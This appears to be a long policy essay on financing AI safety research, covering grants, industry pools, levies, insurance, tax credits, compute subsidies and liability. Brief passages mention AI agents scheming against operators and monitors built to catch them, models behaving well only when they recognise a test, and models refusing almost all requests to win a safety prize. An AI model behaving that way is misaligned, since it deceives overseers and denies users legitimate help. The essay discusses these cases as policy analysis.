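Blomquist and colleagues recommend starting locally. Rules for nuclear power, aviation and food began as national or regional responses to particular accidents and spread later. National institutes such as AISI could therefore come first, with shared funds like the Alignment Project building on them. Waiting for accidents may work less well for AI, however, because Blomquist and colleagues also expect safety measures to be much harder to add after powerful systems are in use.

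### Slow decisions, low pay and changing priorities

Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve its grant to Jacob Tsimerman. The AI Security Institute planned to decide on Alignment Project grants by 19 November 2025, ten weeks after applications closed, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. It announced the awards three months after the planned date, although it may have told the winners sooner.

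AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report their progress. A small non-profit with a £200,000 grant for ten months of work would have to fund the first £20,000 itself. AISI considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases, so the rule favours universities, which have reserves, over new organisations.

Some of the delay has a purpose. AISI allowed only a week to sift the first applications, and most of the remaining time went to improving the shortlisted proposals and having experts review them. Reich complained that private foundations spend without anyone's consent. A public funder has to be able to explain its choices to losing applicants and to Parliament. Officials could still move faster on small grants, where a mistake would waste little money.

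Matching industry pay is a harder problem. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs paying up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay. AISI has nevertheless hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gives them early access to the best models. But its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, now leads Resolution, which plans to pay well above the usual non-profit rates.

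Losing staff does less damage to a public institute than to a company, at least as far as knowledge goes, because departing employees take a company's secrets with them, whereas AISI wants its methods to spread. But AISI does lose the ability to test the next model. The House bill would limit the number of "critical technical experts" the American centre could hire, and Obernolte proposed and then withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. Even if a government can't match private salaries, it can avoid limiting how many specialists it hires.

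Political priorities can change faster than research. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the House bill would change the American name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Blomquist and colleagues observe that presenting AI safety as a national security issue attracts attention and money, but can narrow the range of risks that governments study and make cooperation with other countries harder. The Alignment Project's second round did not open, which researchers who spent the spring preparing for it could not have foreseen.

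Long commitments help make funding more stable. The American bill would cover six years, and the law that created ARIA prevents ministers from dissolving it during its first ten. Neither guarantees continued support for a particular line of research, as ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity shows. Having several funders also helps, since the Alignment Project's other backers could keep paying grants if British ministers lost interest, provided that someone other than AISI could run the competition.

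## Industry funds and compulsory levies

The companies that develop frontier models could also fund safety research through a pool, in which each member pays a set amount and all can use the results. In the five-firm example, a pool raised total research spending from $40 million to $200 million, because the members based it on the 20% of the benefit they capture together rather than the 4% each captures alone. This was still below the $1 billion that would be best for society.

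A pool would also reduce the subsidy needed. Five firms acting separately would reach 1,000 only if an outside funder covered 96% of the cost. A pool would reach 1,000 if the funder covered 80%, because its members together receive a fifth of the benefit.

### Why a voluntary pool unravels

If firms can join or leave freely, and members choose the budget that is best for them as a group, the budget in this example is always 40 per member. Firms outside the pool pay nothing, because the members already fund more research than an outsider would want to pay for.

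| Firms in the pool | Total research | Each member's gain after costs | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 172 | No outsiders |
| 4 | 160 | 163 | 203 |
| 3 | 120 | 151 | 191 |
| 2 | 80 | 135 | 175 |
| No pool | 40 | No members | 140 |

A firm in the full pool of five gains 172 but would gain 203 by leaving. Once it has left, each of the other four could raise its gain from 163 to 191 by leaving too. When only two members remain, each gains 135, less than the 140 it would get if they dissolved the pool, so research falls back to 40.

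An assurance contract addresses this by binding the firms that sign only if enough others sign too. If the contract needs all five firms, a firm that refuses no longer benefits from research the others fund. It gets 140 instead of 172, so it does better to sign. If the contract needs only four, each firm would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign, and the pool fails if two refuse.

But requiring every signature gives every firm a veto. Suppose one firm captured only 1% of the benefit. If it had to pay the same 40 as the others, it would gain about 13 with the pool and about 37 without it, so it would refuse to sign. Dues therefore have to vary with how much each firm would gain, which gives each firm a reason to understate its gain.

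A firm that expects another to refuse has no particular reason to sign. A foundation could solve this by promising each signatory $1 million if the pool failed to form. Each firm would then gain by signing regardless of what the others did, and the foundation would owe nothing if all five signed.

The contract also has to run for several years, or the firms will face the same temptation at each renewal. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) warns that cooperation can collapse in a spiral, as one company's loss of trust leads others to withdraw. Payments into a shared fund require less trust than promises about in-house research, because a company can relabel product work as safety research but cannot easily fake a payment.

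### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with just over $10 million, is the closest thing frontier developers have to a research pool. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, provided part of the money. Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation also contributed.

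The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. In April 2024 it announced grants to researchers it had approached, for work on testing models' abilities and risks. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, only projects on models already in use were eligible. This excluded models that companies were still testing or using only internally.

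An open call for proposals on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents closed in January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. In December the Forum named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who received over $5 million in total, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The average grant was roughly $450,000.

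Several of these grants fit the case for subsidy well. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their operators. The University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI are studying systems of many interacting AIs, an area Delaney and colleagues listed as one companies were likely to neglect. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund also helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Every developer can use such a test, but few customers would pay extra for a model because its maker had commissioned one.

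The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. By November 2026 it had announced no further grants.

The fund is tiny beside the companies' revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $307 billion in 2023, and Microsoft had about $212 billion in its financial year to June, so the whole fund equals about ten minutes of their combined revenue. Most of that revenue had little to do with AI, but a share of the $10 million was a small expense even for a start-up valued in the billions.

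In the five-firm example, a pool would spend five times as much as its members do separately, so the fund is not the kind of pool the theory describes. Its members may benefit very little from outside research, or may prefer to pay for work whose results they control. A small fund may also earn its members most of the goodwill that a large one would.

### Sharing findings without sharing costs

The Forum's members have gone further in sharing information. In March 2025 all six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous abilities in frontier models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

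Under the agreement, members can share information about flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks, about people trying to break into or manipulate their systems, and about models that show worrying abilities in areas such as biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously. If one company found a prompt that got past its safeguards, it could send the prompt to the others in confidence so they could check their own models before an attacker tried it.

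About a year later, the Forum reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Its *Progress Update* also describes unpublished test data on questions that both scientists and attackers might ask. The update gives neither the number of reports nor the number of flaws members fixed as a result, so outsiders cannot judge how much the exchange has achieved.

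The exchange is a club good, and secrecy makes sense when publication would help attackers. But a non-member may have the weakest safeguards. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Sharing also does not fix the original shortage of research, because members exchange what they have already found and nobody has to pay for work that no company wants to do.

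### What competition law allows

Rival companies that work together may worry about breaking American competition law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

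In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work, such as testing each other's models or sharing reports of accidents. But companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear an expensive investigation. Private plaintiffs can sue as well as the government, and can normally recover three times their losses.

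A joint research fund already has some protection from antitrust liability. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge contracts for joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture can also limit damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, so it may not cover an agreement to pause development.

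Felstead proposes amending the act to cover safety pauses that are short, open to review and tied to a specific danger. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Regulators could help without new legislation by issuing guidelines or telling companies in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and by July 2026 they were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

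Joint research calls for caution. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. If AI companies agreed that none would do more safety research than the others, they could save money at the public's expense while appearing to cooperate. A pool should therefore set a minimum contribution and leave members free to spend more.

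The autumn 2026 dispute was mainly about slowing AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman added that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued all four companies on 18 September. They argue that the companies' agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to each company slowing down on its own.

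Proposals for an antitrust exemption have had a poor reception in Washington, though senators tried earlier in the year to put a narrow one into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Huamani also reported that Senator Josh Hawley said at a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the competition experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors.

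A research pool involves much less legal risk than a joint slowdown because it adds research and leaves companies free to compete in selling products. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Four rivals set up the AI Safety Fund without any exemption, so competition law does not convincingly explain its small size.

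### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

A government could leave companies to organise the research but give them a financial reason to do so. In December 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argued for compulsory insurance against catastrophes caused by frontier AI, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The aim is to make each developer bear the cost of other developers' accidents.

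The argument for insurance is that a developer worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage cannot pay for most of it, so the prospect of paying does not give it enough reason to be careful. Insurance makes more money available for compensation. It also gives the insurer its own reason to inspect developers, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Trout says there is a "net regulatory effect" only if the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh this loss of care. Critics point to insurers that underpriced their policies to win customers or settled for superficial safety checks. Trout therefore favours one specialised insurer covering a few large developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would also ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the company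 they insure, since a developer could use one to meet the insurance requirement without sharing any risk with its rivals.

Suppose five developers each have a 0.2% annual chance of causing a $20 billion accident, and the mutual covers the full loss. Its expected payout is $200 million a year. A $30 million research project would cut every developer's risk by a quarter for a year. Each developer's expected loss would fall by only $10 million, so none would pay for the project alone. The mutual would save $50 million, so its members would gain by funding the project together. They could not escape the cost by leaving the mutual, because the law would require them to be insured.

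The incentive depends on how much the policy covers. If the mutual paid at most $2 billion per accident, the same project would save it only $5 million, so it would not fund the research. Victims would still bear any damage above the limit. No policy can pay out after human extinction, so a mutual has no financial reason to study that risk except where the same research also prevents smaller disasters.

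The insurance requirement would also give companies a reason to fund research without obliging them to. A mutual insurer could cover its costs by raising premiums, and owners who all wanted low premiums might agree not to scrutinise one another closely. Setting the premiums would be difficult because there is no record of such catastrophes. Trout addresses this objection and the fear that insurance would replace direct regulation. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company did not fund the article.

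The nuclear industry is a partly encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the institute. Because the institute mainly inspects plants, it is better evidence that a shared risk can make companies monitor one another than that it makes them fund research.

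### Levies in the electricity and gas industries

A levy is a more direct way to stop free-riding, because every firm has to pay. A small levy may not increase total research, because firms can cut their own research budgets by the same amount. In the five-firm example, a levy of 40 each funds the same 200 of research as the voluntary pool, and no firm can leave. Any levy up to about 114 each would leave the firms no worse off than having none. At 114 each, total research would be about 570, which would give society about 98% of the best attainable net benefit.

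A levy of 0.1% on the combined 2023 revenue of Alphabet and Microsoft would have raised about $519 million, close to the $566 million of donations on Manifund's list for 2025. A levy on AI sales alone would be fairer but would need a higher rate to raise the same amount. Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

American energy companies have funded shared research through both voluntary dues and a compulsory charge. After the 1965 blackout, which cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada, Congress considered taxing electricity to pay for research. Partly to avoid the tax, utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972 and paid it voluntary dues. Most had regional monopolies, so sharing results did not help rivals take their customers, and state regulators generally let them recover the dues through electricity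 bills.

Gas companies founded the Gas Research Institute in 1976. Federal regulators let interstate pipelines fund it by adding a small surcharge to the price of the gas they carried, and reviewed its research plan each year. At its peak the surcharge raised roughly $200 million a year. The institute helped pay for Mitchell Energy's first horizontal well in the Barnett Shale in Texas in 1991, well before the shale gas boom.

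| | EPRI | GRI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Voluntary dues from utilities | Regulated surcharge on interstate gas |
| Why companies paid | Avoided a proposed tax; customers covered the dues | Regulators approved the charge; customers covered it |
| When competition arrived | Utilities cut research spending and chose individual programmes | Pipelines discounted the surcharge, and regulators agreed to end it |
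| What happened to the institute | Shrank but survived | Merged with another gas institute in 2000 |

In the 1990s, when regulators began opening electricity markets to competition, utilities became less willing to pay for research that rivals could use. Their total research spending fell by about a third between 1993 and 1996. EPRI's income fell too, and it increasingly let members pay only for the programmes they wanted instead of funding the whole agenda. That made membership more attractive but weakened pooled funding, because members can most easily decline to fund research whose benefits are widely spread.

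Competition reduced the Gas Research Institute's income from the surcharge. Once gas buyers could choose among suppliers and pipelines, a pipeline that charged the full amount risked losing business to one that did not, so many discounted the surcharge. Under a 1998 settlement, the industry and its regulator phased it out by 2004.

AI developers already compete for the same customers, as utilities did after their markets opened. The gas surcharge failed partly because some sellers escaped it, so an American levy on AI would have to cover foreign companies that sell to Americans. Open-weight models would be harder to cover, because people can download them without paying the developer. A levy on computing power could reach some of those users, but it would also charge hospitals and universities that create little risk, and developers could avoid it by training their models abroad.

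### Who sets the agenda

Companies that pay for research will want some control over it. They know where their models fail and which methods they could use, and they are more likely to apply research they helped choose. But they have little reason to fund work that could embarrass them or lead to stricter rules.

The clearest warning about industry funds comes from the American tobacco companies, which from 1954 jointly funded a research body that promised to investigate smoking and health. It paid respectable scientists, but much of their work concerned other possible causes of disease, and the companies used the research to suggest that the danger of smoking was still in doubt.

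There is no evidence that the AI Safety Fund has behaved like this, and its grants include work on dangerous abilities in its funders' models. But it lost its independent manager in 2025, and the companies' industry body now runs it. A better design would let the companies or the law decide how much they pay, and let people with no stake in the companies choose the projects. The AI companies that helped fund the British government's Alignment Project accepted something close to this, since AISI ran the competition. Companies could still suggest topics, provided that researchers had a right to publish and access to models before release.

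Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The body could collect money for research. It is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and charges them fees. It would set standards for testing models, reporting accidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers are undecided. American law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, whereas the companies intend to start the AI body without government oversight. Unless a law made membership compulsory, any of them could stop paying if it disliked the research findings.

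## Tax credits, subsidised computing, prizes and liability

Pools and levies put money into a shared fund. Governments and foundations can also change how much each developer spends on its own safety work by making that work cheaper, paying for its results, or making developers pay for the accidents they cause.

### Tax credits

A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a fraction of what it spends on an activity. With a 25% credit, $1 million of safety research costs the company $750,000 and taxpayers $250,000. In the five-firm example, the firms would raise their total research from $40 million to about $53 million, and taxpayers would pay the extra $13 million. Society's net gain would be about $274 million, but research spending would still be far below the ideal $1 billion, which required a 96% subsidy.

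The United States already has a tax credit for research of every kind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), companies choose between a 20% and a 14% credit, but the average effective rate is 8.2%. The 14% credit applies to research spending above half of the company's average over the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents now, but it raises that average, which reduces later credits by about 7 cents.

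The Congressional Research Service estimates that the best rate would be 14% if society's return on research is twice the company's, and 21% if it is four times the company's. The rule from the five-firm example would give 50% and 75%. The results differ because the two methods treat research's loss of value over time differently. In the service's calculation, a dollar of research has to earn about 24 cents a year. About 17 cents of that offset the loss of value, and spillovers multiply only the remaining 7 cents, which are the return. Nobody has measured society's or companies' returns on AI safety research, so neither method gives a reliable rate for it.

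A credit for all research also makes it cheaper to build more capable models. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give a 25% credit only for work on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The group planned to press Republicans to include it in that year's budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The resulting law restored the immediate deduction of research costs in general. In February 2026 the federal research credit had four parts, none of them for AI safety.

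The publication rule targets findings that companies would otherwise keep secret. If a $40 million project earns a $10 million credit and keeping its findings secret is worth $5 million, the company does better to publish. However, the proposal allows companies to redact findings for security reasons, so a company could leave out whatever its rivals most need.

*AI Security Tax Incentives*, by Haykel, illustrates the plan with a fictional developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the 21% corporate rate, the exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, about 5% of the research cost, while a true credit would save it the full $10 million. A developer that makes a loss owes no tax on profits, so Haykel suggests that its credit could be refundable or tradeable.

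Companies could also game the rule about the previous year's spending. If the credit applies to the whole budget once spending rises, a company that goes from $39 million to $40 million collects $10 million for $1 million of extra spending. If the credit applies only to the increase, an extra dollar this year earns 25 cents but reduces next year's credit by the same amount.

### Relabelling

The main risk of a tax credit for safety is that companies will relabel existing work as safety research. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight qualifying areas, including data privacy, transparency and "human-AI collaboration". Work that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use might qualify under the last of these without making AI safer.

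Companies commonly relabel other expenses as research even when a tax break covers research in general. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* studied a policy that gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a threshold. Reported research spending rose significantly, but relabelled expenses accounted for 24.2% of the reported total. In the study's simulations, thresholds worked better than ordinary credits when relabelling was widespread.

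Britain's experience suggests that enforcement reduces error and fraud in research tax reliefs. Error and fraud accounted for 17.6% of the cost of these reliefs in 2021–22 and 9.9% the next year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). The figure fell to 6.4% in 2023–24, according to Azets' *HMRC annual report 2025-26*. That year it was 11.1% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.2% in the other main scheme.

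Those inspectors had to decide whether a company was doing research at all. Inspectors for a safety credit would also have to decide whether the research made a model safer or merely more capable, and Ren and colleagues found that even safety tests often fail to distinguish the two. The credit would be easier to police if it covered a narrower list of work, such as tests that a company runs and publishes, or tools that it releases for anyone to use.

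In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a tax credit for safety research with incentives for customers to buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. The threat of losing these benefits would give companies a reason to be careful after claiming the credit, but also a reason to hide accidents.

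### Subsidised computing

Developers use computing both to make models safer and to make them more capable, so cheaper computing could either raise or lower the risk of an accident. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the choice. Each firm buys computing at a price $r$ and divides it between safety, $X_s$, and performance, $X_p$. The results are

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

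$p$ is how well the firm's system performs, and $s$ is the odds that the firm avoids a disaster, so an $s$ of 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive each kind of work is, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly results improve with more computing. The most important term is $\theta$, which measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves.

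A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance, $q_i = p_i / \sum_j p_j$. In the main version of the model, a disaster at any firm ruins the prize for everyone. Firm $i$ chooses its computing to maximise

$$u_i = \sigma q_i - (1-\sigma)d_i - r(X_{s,i} + X_{p,i})$$

where $\sigma$ is the chance that no firm causes a disaster and $d_i$ is what a disaster costs the firm. The prize is worth 1.

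Dearer computing makes identical firms safer if, and only if,

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If a firm buys $c$ times as much of both kinds of computing, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by $c^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$, so they fall when $\theta$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half and $\theta$ is 1.5, four times as much computing lowers odds of three to one to about two to one. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the same increase raises them to more than four to one. Firms also change how they divide their computing, so the researchers checked the condition by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, but they did not prove it.

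This condition matters for policies that make computing cheaper for the whole industry. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI servers, data centres and power systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*. In the model, such a subsidy reduces the danger only if safety keeps pace with performance. Jensen and colleagues cite early evidence that some measures of harmlessness improve with scale, but nobody knows the value of $\theta$ for future systems.

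### Subsidising a single firm

In the model, a large enough subsidy to one firm can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the funder likes. The other firms can no longer compete, so that firm can use its subsidised computing for safety instead of speed. A small subsidy can raise the chance of a disaster, because the rivals are still close enough to race.

Which firm to help depends on how much performance makes safety harder. When it makes safety much harder, helping the more productive firm is usually better, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. When the trade-off is weak, helping the less productive firm can work better, because a firm that falls behind cuts corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence for this last effect, though from a simulated race rather than real companies. Participants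 who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

Helping the most safety-conscious firm can also backfire, because its rival may cut safety by more than the favoured firm adds. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more safety-conscious firm reduces the danger when it takes safety much more seriously than its rival, but not when the difference is small.

The result for a very large subsidy assumes that the prize is fixed. If a company gains more from a more capable system even without rivals, it still has a reason to hurry after its rivals drop out.

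The model also covers only the chance of disaster, not who controls the winning system. A subsidy that drives out every rival would give one company enormous economic and political power and leave no competitor able to test its safety claims. A government that had paid to create such a company might be reluctant to regulate it. Every developer would lobby for the subsidy and describe itself as the most careful. Other countries might subsidise their own developers, which would restart the race with more money in it.

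Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises the risk depends on the size of the market. These results support examining mergers case by case, but they are only weak support for paying public money to create a monopoly.

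A funder could instead offer cheap computing to any developer that commits to a given level of safety, an idea that Jensen and colleagues leave for future work. The funder would have to check the developer's whole budget, because a company that receives 1,000 chips for safety can use them as agreed while moving 1,000 of its own from safety to capability research.

The effect of extra safety computing also depends on where it comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. In one scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking computing from customers and doing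 much of the safety work early lowers the chance to 51%.

### Spending cheaper safety on speed

When something becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes risk compensation from crowding out, because a company that compensates in this way may do as much safety work as before but build or release something more dangerous.

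Both effects can occur at once in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Suppose two identical firms race, with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\theta$ all equal to one half, and a disaster costs each firm as much as winning would earn it. If the price of computing is such that each firm has five-to-one odds of avoiding disaster, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 31%.

Suppose a foundation pays for a discovery that doubles the productivity of safety work, $A$, and gives it to both firms. If they changed nothing else, the chance of disaster would fall to 17%. But each firm now risks less by going faster, so it cuts its safety computing by about a quarter and increases its performance computing by half. The chance of disaster settles at about 21%, so the firms' response cancels nearly 30% of the improvement.

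*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gets a similar result from a different model. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the three racing companies keep the same pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of computing they give to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements the paper tests, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Both calculations use assumed values, so the similar percentages are not evidence about real companies.

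Risk compensation can outweigh the original improvement. In a simple model from *Notes on risk compensation*, a single company chooses a level of capability $C$, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$, where $S$ is the amount of safety work. The company values a catastrophe at zero and survival at $C + k$, where $k$ is the value it places on surviving without AI. Its best choice is $C = S - k$. If $k$ is 1 and safety work rises from 2 to 4, the company raises capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%.

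Aircraft show how making a technology safer can lead to more accidents. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much less dangerous, because there was little to gain from flying more recklessly. The worrying result for AI depends on companies always having much to gain from more capability.

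*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which riskier systems can offset a safety improvement, but only under restrictive assumptions that its makers think are very unlikely to hold. Funders should therefore expect safety research to lose some of its benefit, but they have little reason to think it will do more harm than good. They can limit the loss by favouring work that detects danger over work that mainly makes companies comfortable releasing stronger models.

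### Computing credits for outside researchers

AI companies also give computing to researchers they do not employ. On 24 August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, which had recently released two open-weight models, offered grants for safety research on such models. According to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), each grant is worth up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting models through further training.

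The suggested topics include safeguards that survive attempts to remove them, and ways to estimate the worst someone could do with a model after its release. Both suit a subsidy, because anyone who releases an open-weight model could use the results, and the people the results protect may never be customers.

Computing credits can cost the company that provides them much less than their face value. If a company with spare chips spends $15,000 to provide $50,000 of computing, the researcher gets more computing than $15,000 in cash would buy. But credits don't pay salaries, and they encourage researchers to build their work around the company's service. A company could also overstate its spending on safety by counting the credits at full price. Researchers could use them for ordinary product development, so grants should require a published result. Credits from several companies, or a government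 computing service, would make it easier to study problems that embarrass any one company.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

A funder who offers a prize pays only for success, doesn't have to guess which team is best, and can make publication a condition of payment. However, the teams bear the risk of failure. A team that spends $10 million on a project with a one-in-four chance of success needs a prize of at least $40 million to break even on average, unless the result is worth something to it without the prize. Small groups without money of their own cannot fund the work before a prize is paid, and several teams may pay for the same experiments.

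An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a stated description, at a stated price, if someone makes it. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers received an extra $3.50 a dose on early sales to poor countries, and in return agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years.

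By 2020 the programme had reached more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives, according to an estimate by Michael Kremer, an economist who helped design it, and two colleagues. Coverage also rose faster than for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. But the first two vaccines were close to approval when the commitment began, so it mainly paid companies to build factories and supply poor countries. The programme is weaker evidence that a commitment can lead to a discovery.

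Funders who promise to buy a vaccine can specify which strains of a bacterium it must cover and which children it must protect. A model that does not deceive its operators is much harder to specify. If the funder publishes a test, developers can train their models to pass it. A model could win a prize for resisting harmful requests by refusing almost all requests. A model might also behave well only when it recognises the test, and nobody can wait for a rare catastrophe to find out whether a safeguard works. Some of the most useful results are negative, such as evidence that a popular method fails, and buyers would not think to request them.

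Prizes suit narrower problems with answers that others can check. A funder could offer money for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. It could also hide a flaw in a model and pay the first team whose published method finds it, using fresh flaws to make sure the method works more than once.

Purchase commitments could reward the use of safety research as well as its discovery. A foundation might pay the maker of a free testing tool $100,000 for every developer that ran it on all its new models for a year and published the results. That would reward a tool that works in practice, though the maker could sign up developers who run it and ignore the results. The foundation would have to promise the money in a binding contract, because it would be tempted to pay less once the tool existed.

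### Making companies pay for accidents

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and halves a 1% chance of a $5 billion accident. On average it prevents $25 million of harm, so a company that would have to pay for all the damage has a reason to buy it. A company that would bear only a tenth of the damage does not.

Unlike a subsidy, liability does not require officials to decide what counts as safety research. Unlike a tax credit, it also discourages companies from taking more risks, because it makes speed more expensive when speed is dangerous. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, this is like raising the cost of a disaster, $d$, which gives firms a reason to move computing from performance to safety.

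For the everyday errors in Tsoy's model, fines and subsidies both increase investment in safety. Fines reduce profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies increase profits but cost public money. Taxes on the same companies could cover part of that cost.

Liability works worst for the largest harms because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Cutting the chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $100 million to society, but only $10 million to a company worth $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the policy's limit, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

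Companies can also reduce their liability without becoming safer. They can put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, or write contracts that pass the risk to customers. Where liability depends on carelessness, a company may avoid studying a danger because its research could help someone sue it. Some engineers at self-driving car companies had a similar reason for secrecy, because they worried that crash records would reveal who was liable.

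### Why liability and research subsidies work together

Liability also does little to reward findings that help rivals. Suppose a safety method costs $60 million to discover and $5 million for each of five companies to apply, and each company that applies it prevents $20 million of expected harm to bystanders. If all five apply it, the total cost is $85 million and the expected harm prevented is $100 million, so the method is worth developing. In the table, the grant pays for the discovery and requires publication, and companies care only about profit.

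| Policy | Discovery | Use | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody pays for it | None | 0 |
| Liability alone | Nobody pays for it | None | 0 |
| Grant alone | The grant pays for it | None | −$60 million |
| Liability and grant | The grant pays for it | All five companies | $15 million |

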